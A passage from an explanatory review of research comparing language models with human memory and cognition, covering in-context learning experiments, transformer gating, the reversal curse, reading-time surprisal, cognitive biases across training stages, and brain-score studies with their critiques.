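If the model favors sad entries or Leeds regardless of the passage's mood, that bias appears in both terms and cancels out. Suppose S is 30% and H is 20% after the sad passage, and the figures are reversed after the happy one. The effect is then about 0.81, while a model unaffected by the mood would score 0.

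A positive score would show that the passage influenced retrieval, but perhaps through something other than emotion. The dead garden and the growing tumour might both suggest illness, for example. So the next step is to remove the emotion from the model's activity. If v is an emotion vector of length 1 and h is the activity at some token, researchers can replace h with:

h − (h·v)v

This removes only the part of h that lies along v. They could use the altered activity to compute only the keys for the diary entries and keep the original values, so that the model could no longer find an entry by its emotion but could still read its content. In a separate run, they could do the same for the queries at the end of the prompt. If emotional similarity selects the entry, either change should reduce the effect of mood. Removing random directions of the same size should not, and the model should still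 be able to answer a factual question, such as which town the train was going to when the tumour had grown.

Removing a single vector might not be enough. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along almost entirely different directions, and a diary could involve either set. If the effect survived the removal, the researchers would have to rule out emotional information elsewhere before concluding that emotion played no part.

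Further versions could distinguish between the theories:

- To test for a lasting mood, put several pages of neutral text after the garden passage, and in some runs prevent the later text from attending to the passage. In a person, the mood might persist without any memory of the garden.
- To compare spreading activation with nearest-neighbour retrieval, include mildly sad and very sad entries and induce a mild sadness. A simple network would favour the saddest entry, and a nearest-neighbour search the mild one.
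- To test mood-dependent memory, place neutral entries next to sad or happy passages and see whether restoring the mood helps the model find them. The effect is unreliable in people, so a large one in a model would be a difference from human memory.

Even a strong effect would fit the actress argument, since the model might only be predicting the diarist well. A stricter test would replace the last line with a factual question that identifies the happy entry by a small detail, such as the weather that day, so that the garden passage is irrelevant to the answer. If the sad version still made the model more likely to name the wrong town, mood-congruent retrieval would be making its answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the actress argument is right.

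The test should include base models as well as assistants. Sofroniew and colleagues found that assistant training made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active just before Claude's replies, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. This shift alone wouldn't affect the score, because it would be present after both passages. But an assistant that had learned to comfort its users might respond to sadness by mentioning a cheerful memory, which would look like human mood repair. If a base model didn't do this, that would suggest assistant training was responsible.

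If a model writes sad invented memories when steered toward sadness but shows no preference for the sad diary entries, sadness affects what it writes but doesn't help it search. In that respect, the model would be like the listener in the Stanford Encyclopedia who is tearful without knowing why.

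## Training experiments that separate data from architecture and task

Most of the experiments described so far tested finished models, so they couldn't separate the effects of data, task and architecture. To separate them, researchers train new models that differ in only one of the three. These models are usually far smaller than commercial ones, and few of the experiments were designed to explain human-like memory, but the results show where models get some of the abilities that are compared to human memory.

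### Training data with clusters and rare items

In-context learning means learning something new from the context window without changing the weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this ability depends on the statistics of the training data. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A transformer saw eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

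In some training sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times among the first eight. The model could label the ninth drawing correctly either by storing the label in its weights during training or by looking it up in the context. In the other sequences the characters were random, so the context rarely helped.

After training, the researchers tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each. To test learning in the weights, they asked about a character from training that did not appear in the context.

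As the number of bursty sequences in training rose, the model used the context better and stored less in its weights. In-context learning also required many characters, each of them rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved it, as did giving each character several possible labels, much as a word can have several meanings.

Language models can use their context and also remember facts from training, but most of these small models did only one or the other. Chan and colleagues trained a model that did both by making some characters much more common than others, with the probability of the character ranked x proportional to 1/xᵅ. When α was 1, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters (including rotated and flipped versions) made up about 29% of the drawings. The model stored the common characters in its weights and still learned new ones from the context. When α was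 0, making all characters equally common, the model only used the context, and when α was much higher than 1, it lost the ability to learn from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, but the best value for producing both abilities may depend on the details of training.

Human writing has all these properties. Names and topics come in clusters, as in the headlines that Anderson and Schooler counted, and most words are rare. The experiment therefore supports data as a cause, but through its statistical distribution. The argument for convergence depends on text carrying traces of how its writers think, and the experiment's results did not depend on such traces. Architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance at in-context learning when trained on the same sequences.

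### A model trained on DNA

If the right statistics in the training data are enough for in-context learning, a model should also be able to learn in context after training on data that nobody wrote. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA, with the base versions of Qwen3, which were trained on text. The largest models in the two families used comparable amounts of computation in training.

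The researchers wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, such as reversing the string or swapping every 0 and 1. Each prompt gave between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string. They replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen nucleotides for Evo2 and two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3.

In both families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same amount. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%. Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse than either, and it didn't improve with more examples.

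The comparison doesn't show that DNA is better training material than text, because the prompt format favored the DNA model. Long runs of a few symbols are normal in DNA but unusual in writing, and the prompts left out the arrows and line breaks that Qwen3 would have seen in training. Qwen3's scores rose sharply with prompts that used actual 0s and 1s, but its training data had included such puzzles, so that comparison would have favored Qwen3.

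Each model's training data did affect which rules it performed well on. Qwen3 was better than Evo2 at shifting a string one place to the right. Breslow and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter shift can ruin a gene and is therefore extremely rare in DNA. Qwen3 also did better on rules that depend on counting, while Evo2 did better on rules that change the whole string.

This is strong evidence that in-context learning doesn't require human data. It suggests that in-context learning comes from training a model to predict the next item in data with enough structure. Breslow and colleagues allow that DNA and language may share the statistical properties that matter, which would fit the results of Chan and colleagues. Evo2 combines attention with convolutions, operations that mix each item with its neighbours, so a pure transformer isn't necessary either.

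Breslow and colleagues did not look inside Evo2 to see how it finds the rules, but they cite previous work in which DNA models copied earlier parts of a sequence much as induction heads do. If that kind of retrieval develops in a model of DNA, finding it in a language model is poor evidence that the model acquired it from human writers.

### How models space the years

The content of human text should matter more for what a model treats as similar. In *The Other Mind* (AAAI 2026), Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They were looking for a pattern like the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people perceive many quantities on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between one candle and two looks much larger than that between 101 and 102.

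For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the predicted distance is:

|log|R − i| − log|R − j||

If R is 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is about 0.69, while the distance between 1715 and 1725 is about 0.03, even though both pairs are ten years apart. When the years are on opposite sides of R, the distance is the sum of the two logarithms instead of their difference.

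In most of the models, this formula predicted the ratings better than one that treated the years as ordinary numbers or one that counted differing digits. The pattern was clearer in larger models. Li and colleagues fixed R at 2025, but also estimated each model's reference year without assuming one. The estimates were fairly clear for five models, ranging from 2010 for the largest Llama model to 2024 for GPT-4o.

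The open models also showed signs of the same pattern internally. Between 0.7% and 1.7% of the units in the feed-forward layers responded more strongly to a number when the prompt described it as a year. In several of the larger models, the average activity of the most selective units was lowest near the present and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it.

Li and colleagues tested whether the pattern comes from the training text by examining three embedding models, which convert text into vectors that represent its meaning. Vectors for years in the distant past clustered together, as did vectors for future years, perhaps because few events distinguish one future year from another. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the text and the models' architecture both contribute to how the models represent time.

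That is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training data. Embedding models are themselves trained neural networks, and two of the three belong to the Qwen and Gemini families, which were also among the models tested. A more direct test would be to train the same network on text that stops in 1950 and see whether its reference year moves back to about 1950. The study gives moderate support to data as a cause. Even if the data is responsible, a model could learn to compress the past just because people write more about recent years, without learning anything about how people experience time.

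### A working-memory task without any human text

Other researchers kept the transformer and gave it a task from psychology. Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. On one influential account, circuits linking the frontal cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, act as its gates. An input gate controls whether an item enters working memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored items affect what the person does next.

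The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms* gives an example from the neuroscientist Michael Frank. Someone messages you to ask you to book dinner for six, mentions that Mary is gluten free, and also asks you to buy groceries. You store the two requests separately, then retrieve the fact about Mary when you choose a restaurant but not when you go shopping.

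Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, turned a laboratory test of this ability into sequences of symbols. The model has to keep track of two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step it sees an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must say whether the symbol is the same as the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. In this example, register A starts with 4 and register B with 3:

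| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | A | 5 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore | B | 4 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Store | B | 6 | Different | 5 | 6 |
| Ignore | A | 5 | Same | 5 | 6 |

The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. It learned only from 100,000 of these sequences. The researchers first examined a model that answered every test question correctly, and found that it worked in two stages:

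1. The heads in the first layer gather the instruction, register and symbol from each step into a single vector.
2. The heads in the second layer look for the step that last stored something in the relevant register, and compare its symbol with the current one.

In the second layer, the keys act as input gates. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" only 0.4%. The queries act as output gates, because they select the register that the current question is about.

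To test whether the model relied on these gates, the researchers used path patching, which replaces one part of a model's activity and leaves the rest unchanged. They changed a "store" to "ignore", recorded the resulting keys, and inserted only those keys into a run on the original sequence. The model's attention moved away from that step every time, and its answer changed to match the altered sequence. When they instead changed the register in the query, the model looked up the other register.

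The network was not designed with gates and was trained on no human-written text, so the study is evidence that the task is one cause of the gating. The architecture also helped, because a transformer's separate keys and queries can serve as gates. Frank's colleague Ellie Pavlick suggests that pressures in the learning environment might make such solutions "inevitable".

In a follow-up, however, the same data, task and architecture produced different mechanisms. The researchers trained 20 more copies of the model from different random starting points. Five answered every question correctly, and three of those soon passed both tests for gating. The other 15 answered between 94% and 99.99% correctly, but many failed the gating tests, with scores as low as 49%. Gating was more common in the models with perfect accuracy, which fits the contravariance principle that a stricter requirement leaves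 fewer solutions.

The likeness to the brain is also fairly abstract. In the theory of human gating, an ignored item never enters working memory, whereas in the transformer it stays in the context window with a key that attracts almost no attention. The study included no brain recordings. The Carney Institute calls the network ChatGPT-like, and its basic design is similar, but the network had only four attention heads and was trained only on this task.

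### Associative recall in other architectures

If the task determines the mechanism, networks with different architectures should solve the same task in similar ways. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) compared transformers with newer alternatives on a simple memory test. A model reads pairs such as "A 6, I 9, C 7, P 1" and must then give the partner of a letter, so "C" should produce 7. The version in the paper used about 8,000 symbols and asked for several partners at a time.

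A recurrent model can't look back at the pairs and has only a fixed-size internal state. In that respect it is more like a person than a transformer is. Earlier studies had concluded that recurrent models could pass this test only if the state was about as large as the sequence was long. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that much of the problem came from training. Recurrent models succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of the adjustments made during training), which earlier researchers had often missed. With the right learning rate, a recurrent model called Mamba could handle sequences much longer than its state was wide.

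Okpekpe and Orvieto then gave each model only one layer. The transformer got 2% right and Mamba got 99%. An induction head needs an earlier layer to record that "C" came before "7", and a one-layer transformer doesn't have one. When they added a convolution, which can mix in the preceding symbol, the one-layer transformer also reached 99%.

Mamba still scored 98% without its own convolution, so it must have another way of linking the pairs. Its training didn't resemble the formation of induction heads either, although its error changed suddenly, as often happens when they form. The two architectures also benefit from different kinds of scaling. On a related test that required copying a whole string, a Mamba model with 24 narrow layers scored 16%, while one with 12 wider layers and the same number of parameters scored 100%.

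This is evidence that architecture is a cause of the mechanism, since the data and task were the same. It also weakens any inference from shared behaviour to a shared mechanism. If two artificial networks can match each other's scores on associative recall while working differently, a person and a transformer can too. The task is easy, though, so defenders of contravariance would expect it to have several solutions. The results also make the failure of recurrent networks in the Omniglot experiment a little less conclusive, although Chan and colleagues searched widely for good training settings.

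### Larger models and human reading times

A model can get better at predicting the next word without its expectations becoming more like a reader's. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to look longer at words with higher surprisal, so surprisal can predict reading times.

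In early studies, better language models predicted reading times more accurately, but this stopped being true as models grew. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reviews findings that the fit to reading times improves until a transformer has learned from about 2 billion tokens and then gets worse. A child takes in roughly 100 million words by the age of 12, so the decline starts well beyond the amount of language a child needs.

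One explanation is that large models are too good at predicting rare words. Someone reading about an obscure chemist may pause at the name, while a model trained on extensive text about the chemist predicts it easily. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) adds that larger models predict too little reading time for names and too much for function words such as "of". *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects another explanation, that the test passages were already in the models' training data.

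Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. A reader's eyes usually stay on a word for less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before it has fully worked out what the sentence means. Language models learn these simple statistics early in training and more complicated ones later.

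To test this, the researchers followed several families of models through training and compared their surprisals with eye movements from two collections, one of which included 470 people reading short passages. A model's surprisals fitted reading times best at about the point in training when the surprisals were closest to the simple statistics. For the Pythia models on the short passages, the fit to reading times and the closeness to the simple statistics rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.99.

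Results on other measures are mixed. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar decline for brain scans. But Michaelov and Levy cite research in which better models more accurately predicted the N400, an electrical brain response 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. As models get larger, their predictions may therefore become less like the quick guesses that guide the eyes and more like some slower part of comprehension.

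The decline comes from the training task combined with far more data than any person reads. The task rewards every improvement in prediction, including those that make a model better at predicting text than human readers are.

### Transformers that forget

If transformers differ from people partly because they can consult every earlier word, removing that ability might make them more human-like. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested this in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, using small models trained on two child-sized collections of text. One collection had 10 million words, about what a child takes in over the first two to five years, and the other had 100 million. More than half of the text was transcribed speech.

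They multiplied each attention weight by a retention value B that depends on d, the distance in tokens to the earlier word:

B(d) = 1 if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)) if d ≥ E

Here n is the length of the context window, e is the same constant as in softmax, and α controls the strength of forgetting. E is the size of a buffer in which memory is perfect, like the brief echo people retain of what they have just heard. For example, with a window of 256 tokens, a buffer of 10 and α at 2, retention is 1 for the nearest words, 0.64 just outside the buffer and 0.17 at a distance of 100 tokens.

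Without the buffer, forgetting made the models worse at predicting text, and they began to misspell words. With the buffer, they predicted text slightly better than models with perfect memory. They also did better on a grammar test that checks whether a model rates sentences like "the cats sleep" as more likely than "the cats sleeps", by 1.0 percentage points with the smaller collection and 2.3 with the larger one. The gain in prediction was about the same size as the random variation between training runs, but it was consistent when the researchers compared pairs of runs with identical starting points.

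The forgetful models were nevertheless worse at predicting human reading times. This held for both amounts of training text and for two ways of measuring reading. The usual explanations for why better models fit reading times worse don't work here. Superhuman reading can't be the reason, because the models had seen far too little text. The fit was worst for rare words, as the memorisation explanation predicts, but the models didn't underestimate how long people spend on them.

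Other researchers reported that a preference for recent words improves the fit to reading times. One group added the preference to a trained model and adjusted it to match the reading data, and another let the preference vary between attention heads. Thamma and Heilbron used one fixed rule throughout training, and they think these differences in method probably explain why their results differ.

The models had the same data, task and starting points, so the differences between them come from the architecture. Forgetting presumably helps because most grammatical links are between nearby words, so a model with little data benefits from a built-in preference for them. Thamma and Heilbron expect the advantage to shrink with billions of words of training data, from which a model can learn the same preference. The more human-like memory also made the models' expectations less human-like, which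 is a problem for the hope of getting human-like behaviour by copying human limits one at a time.

### Biases before and after assistant training

A trait could also enter a language model at different stages of training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where this happens for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. To test for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate, they asked models what percentage of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74%. The score is positive if the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, and negative if they shift the opposite way.

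Researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions and answers, each originally used to turn one of the models into an assistant. They trained each model on each set three times and measured 32 biases. If biases come from assistant training, models trained on the same set should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores.

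The starting model mattered more than the instructions. The researchers measured how well each grouping fitted the scores, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are completely separate. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. The difference is real, but the groups are only weakly separated. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained as assistants showed the same pattern.

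The scores for individual biases complicate the conclusion. The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes over gambles that pay more on average, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable:

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, assistant | T5, pretrained | T5, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
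| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained models showed hardly any of these biases until they were trained as assistants. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that later training brings out. Human data doesn't reliably produce human biases, since OLMo also learned from human text but ended up with the reverse of the human bias on two of the three measures.

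The study shows which training stage matters more, but it can't separate the effects of architecture, pretraining text and prediction task, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. Separating them would require pretraining new models from scratch, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. None of the study's 32 scores measures recall. If researchers ever find mood-congruent retrieval in an assistant, the same cross-training method could help identify the training stage that produced it.

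### The reversal curse

People who study the pair "candle–river" can usually recall "river" from "candle" about as easily as "candle" from "river". Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that newly learned associations are symmetric in this way, and in 2002 Michael Kahana reported that people who can recall a pair in one direction can nearly always recall it in the other. Associations built up over a lifetime, by contrast, are often lopsided, as with "mango" and "fruit", and people recalling a list tend to move forwards.

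A language model trained on a fact stated in one order often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements that linked a name to a description. The models could answer questions in the order they had learned, but in the reverse order they did no better than if they had never seen the fact. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

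The training task is the most obvious cause. Training a model on the sentence "Marta Quill wrote The Salt Ladder" raises the probability of the title after the name, but doesn't train the model to produce the name after the title. A person who reads the sentence can think about it in either order.

Architecture also matters. In a memory like Kohonen's, the matrix M that stores a key and a value works in both directions. Multiplying M by the key retrieves the value, and multiplying the transpose of M by the value retrieves the key. A transformer only runs its weights forwards, so a fact stored as a link from the name to the title doesn't help with a query that starts with the title.

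The reversal curse affects facts stored in a model's weights, not facts in its context window. If the prompt includes the sentence naming Marta Quill as the author of The Salt Ladder, a model can easily answer who wrote the book, because attention can locate the title and retrieve the name next to it. For reversal, the contrast between a transformer's two kinds of memory is therefore sharper than any comparable contrast in people, who can reverse a pair they learned yesterday.

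Changing how language models are trained can reduce their difficulty recalling associations in reverse. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced it by training models on text in both its normal order and a reversed order that kept names intact. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It beat GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem. Both methods used ordinary human text, so the asymmetry came mainly from the order in which models had to predict the words.

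Current assistants can often get around the curse without such changes. They can search the web, or generate likely candidates and check each one in the direction they learned. For famous people, the training data probably also contains the fact in both orders by now. A better test uses obscure or newly invented facts and allows no search or time to reason, so it shows whether the stored association itself works in both directions.

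## Comparing internal representations across models and with human brains

Researchers can also compare a language model directly with a brain by giving both the same story and testing whether the model's internal activity predicts the listener's brain activity. The standard method is an encoding model, which uses regression to predict brain activity from the language model's vectors. The encoding model's accuracy on new material is called the language model's brain score.

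Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used this method with recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds. The scanner took a reading every two seconds. The procedure has four steps:

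1. Run the text through the language model and record the vector for each word at one layer.
2. Spread each word's vector over the following seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow, which gives one vector per scan.
3. For each of 416 brain regions, fit weights that turn these vectors into the region's activity, using eight of the nine parts of the recording.
4. Predict the region's activity during the ninth part and correlate the prediction with the real activity. Repeat this with each part held out in turn, and average the results.

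In step 3, the regression finds the weights w that minimise:

Σₜ (yₜ − xₜ·w)² + λ w·w

Here yₜ is the region's activity in scan t, and xₜ is the language model's vector for that scan. The second term, scaled by λ, keeps the weights small. Without it, the regression could easily fit random noise in the training scans, because each vector has 768 entries.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of how the brain responds to a story couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how well recordings agree when the same person hears a story twice or when different people hear it. If only 10% of the variation in a region's activity repeats across recordings, a model that predicts 5% of the variation accounts for half of what is explainable. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the model looks better than it is.

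A high score also doesn't show why the model predicts the brain. Suppose activity in some brain region rises during each passage as the reader builds up a picture of the events. If part of the model's vector tracks position in the passage, the regression can predict the rise from that part alone, and the model gets a high score. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, represents each token with 1,600 numbers, and some combination of them will probably correlate with almost any simple property of a text.

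### What the early brain scores seemed to show

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most cited study of its kind. GPT2-XL matched the recordings best, and it accounted for all the explainable variation in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained models, whose weights were still random, also did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer architecture itself was somewhat brain-like.

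In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity with electrodes instead of a scanner. GPT-2's vectors, which depend on each word's context, predicted activity at more electrodes than static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. They argued that people and language models share computational principles, including prediction. The same year, Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King argued that brains and language models partially converge. They also found that as training continues, how well a model's representations match brain activity can stop tracking how well it predicts words.

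If Schrimpf and colleagues were right, the training task would be an important cause of any similarity between models and brains, and architecture would also contribute. Both conclusions depend on what the brain scores measured.

### How much simple features explain

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They focused on one in which people read passages of three or four sentences while an fMRI scanner recorded their response to each sentence. That set came from two experiments, one with nine readers and the other with six.

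The original analysis had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. This makes the test too easy, because scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no information about language, only which sentences belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. These features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 81.5% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second.

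The researchers then held out whole passages for testing, which removes this advantage, and compared GPT2-XL with features that anyone could compute from the text. The table gives the share of raw variation that each set of features predicted:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The same, plus static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
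| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the second experiment, length, position and static embeddings predicted brain activity slightly better than GPT2-XL did. In both experiments, GPT2-XL added only a little predictive power beyond these features.

Sentence length and position also explained nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL predicted, 98.4% in one experiment and 100% in the other. The researchers represented each sentence as the sum of its token vectors. One of the network's nonlinear functions gives each token's vector a slightly positive average even when the weights are random, so longer sentences have larger sums. The random vectors that mark token positions give sentences at the same place in a passage similar representations. These results suggest that the untrained network's score is very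 weak evidence about whether transformers process language in a brain-like way.

Hadidi and colleagues later extended their analysis to more than 40 models. When the test used whole passages, sentences or stories, skill at predicting the next word no longer correlated significantly with brain scores among models that use context. The original correlation had mainly reflected the difference between those models and static embeddings. The argument for convergence depends on better text predictors having more brain-like representations, and these recordings don't support that.

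The criticism has limits. Hadidi and colleagues point out that most studies with other recordings avoided the random split, and that studies with longer stories and more data often do find a correlation between prediction and brain scores. Position may also be more than a trivial feature. In one of the three sets of recordings, activity at many electrodes rises through each sentence as the reader works out its meaning. A model could predict that rise because it tracks position or because it also builds up a meaning, and the sentences are too short and similar to show which.

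### Scores that hold across languages and layers

Yang and colleagues avoided the random split by always testing on a complete part of the recording. They found that vectors from multilingual BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages. These included the main language areas and others that help people follow a story. So the correspondence is real and fairly general, but small. Averaged over large networks of regions, the highest correlation was 0.038, which explains about 0.1% of the raw variation. Yang and colleagues didn't divide this by a noise ceiling.

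They then tested several explanations that would make the correspondence more interesting. If the model and the brain processed language in the same order of stages, early layers should best predict areas that handle sound, and later layers should best predict areas that handle meaning. They found no such progression, although the model's vectors changed steadily from layer to layer. A layer's brain score also didn't correlate with how well the layer could predict words, or with how many dimensions its vectors effectively used.

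FastText, a static embedding model that gives each word a fixed vector, had a higher average brain score than BERT in all three languages. But in 46 of the 416 regions, BERT's last layer predicted some variation that its initial, context-free vectors missed. The initial vectors added nothing to the last layer's predictions in any region. So context contributes, though in this study it contributed less than the meanings of individual words.

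One reason may be that BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while the listeners had heard everything up to that point. *The Little Prince* is also a simple story, and Yang and colleagues suggest that context might matter more in material with more ambiguity or longer connections between events.

They conclude that a brain score shows that a model contains information related to brain activity, but not that the model and the brain reach that information through the same steps. In terms of the three levels of explanation, the scores compare representations, which are only half of an algorithm. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) similarly argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that a model that explains how people process language must predict human behaviour from the same kind of input and also correspond to the brain's mechanisms at some level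 of abstraction. They argue that current models do neither, but can still show what is possible, such as learning a grammatical pattern without an innate rule for it.

### A stricter test, and what it can't settle

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set out four requirements for saying that a model aligns with a brain:

1. The model's vectors must predict brain activity better than simple features do, and also better than distorted versions of the same vectors, such as vectors shifted in time or computed from shuffled words.
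2. Its pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern that those parts show with each other.
3. Removing one kind of information from the vectors, such as surprisal, must damage the matching predictions more than the others.
4. The match must come reasonably close to the match between one brain recording and another.

Jia applied these to recordings from three sources, two using electrodes and one measuring the brain's magnetic fields. The models ranged from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. Of 414 comparisons at the first stage, 196 beat the simple features, but none of those also beat the best distorted version. None of the 146 final verdicts was positive.

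The second requirement is good because a model might predict every region a little and still get the relations between regions wrong. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes the same requirement for models of vision. But Jia's negative result is weaker than it looks. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons produced a positive correlation, so most had no successful prediction to explain. All six models were small, and 134 of the 146 verdicts came from the magnetic recordings.

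Human brain recordings didn't always pass either. When Jia used them in place of a model, they met the second requirement on all nine measures when compared across sessions in one source, but failed on all nine when compared across people in another. If one person's brain can fail to align with another's by this standard, a language model's failure doesn't show that it works differently from a brain. Jia accepts that the result applies only to the models and recordings tested, and that larger models might do better.

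### Models that specialise

A more informative approach is to change a model in a known way and predict where its match with the brain should improve. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Phi-4. They made each model an "expert" in one of six domains: the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract ideas. They did so either by instructing the model to focus on the domain or by training it further on relevant text. Each expert then processed the stories or passages that people had heard or read in a brain scanner.

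For each domain, the researchers used a database of published brain studies to find the regions most often linked with it. They ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted activity inside those regions than outside them. If specialisation made no difference, the matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5, so they measured the effect as:

3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

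The effect was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and set of recordings, and statistically significant in 12. It was clearest when LLaMA was instructed to be an expert and the recordings came from three people who had listened to many stories. In that case, the effect was 1.56 and the matching expert ranked first or second in every domain.

The controls suggest that this isn't just a side effect of changing the model. Models specialised in topics such as zebra stripes and typewriter repair didn't produce the same pattern. Training on text rewritten in pirate English and similar styles changed LLaMA's predictions nearly four times as much as the real specialisation did, but the changes didn't fall in the expected regions. Giving the models a list of words from the domain instead of the instruction worked less well in seven of nine comparisons.

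Specialisation barely changed LLaMA's accuracy over the whole brain, with gains of 0.1% from instructions and 1.0% from training, neither significant. A single whole-brain score would therefore not have shown the effect. But the effect is small. Across all 62 participants, the matching expert's correlation with activity in its regions was about 0.001 higher than the other experts'.

This is better evidence of a shared organisation than an ordinary brain score, because the researchers predicted where the match would improve. It also suggests that models trained on text represent things that the brain handles mostly outside its language areas. But the likeness is in what the models represent, and models and brains could produce those representations by entirely different steps. For example, a model told to concentrate on space probably gives more weight to where things are in the story, and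 brain regions that deal with space respond to the same details.

The results fit the idea that human data is one cause of the resemblance. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between models and fMRI recordings appear only for models trained on human language, which also fits this idea. But we would expect this finding even if the models learned nothing about how people think, because a model that has never seen a language can't represent what its words mean.

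### Whether models grow more alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Photographs and captions both come from the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should find the same underlying structure. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

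To test this, they needed a way to compare networks whose vectors have different lengths and meanings. Their measure uses only which items each network places close together:

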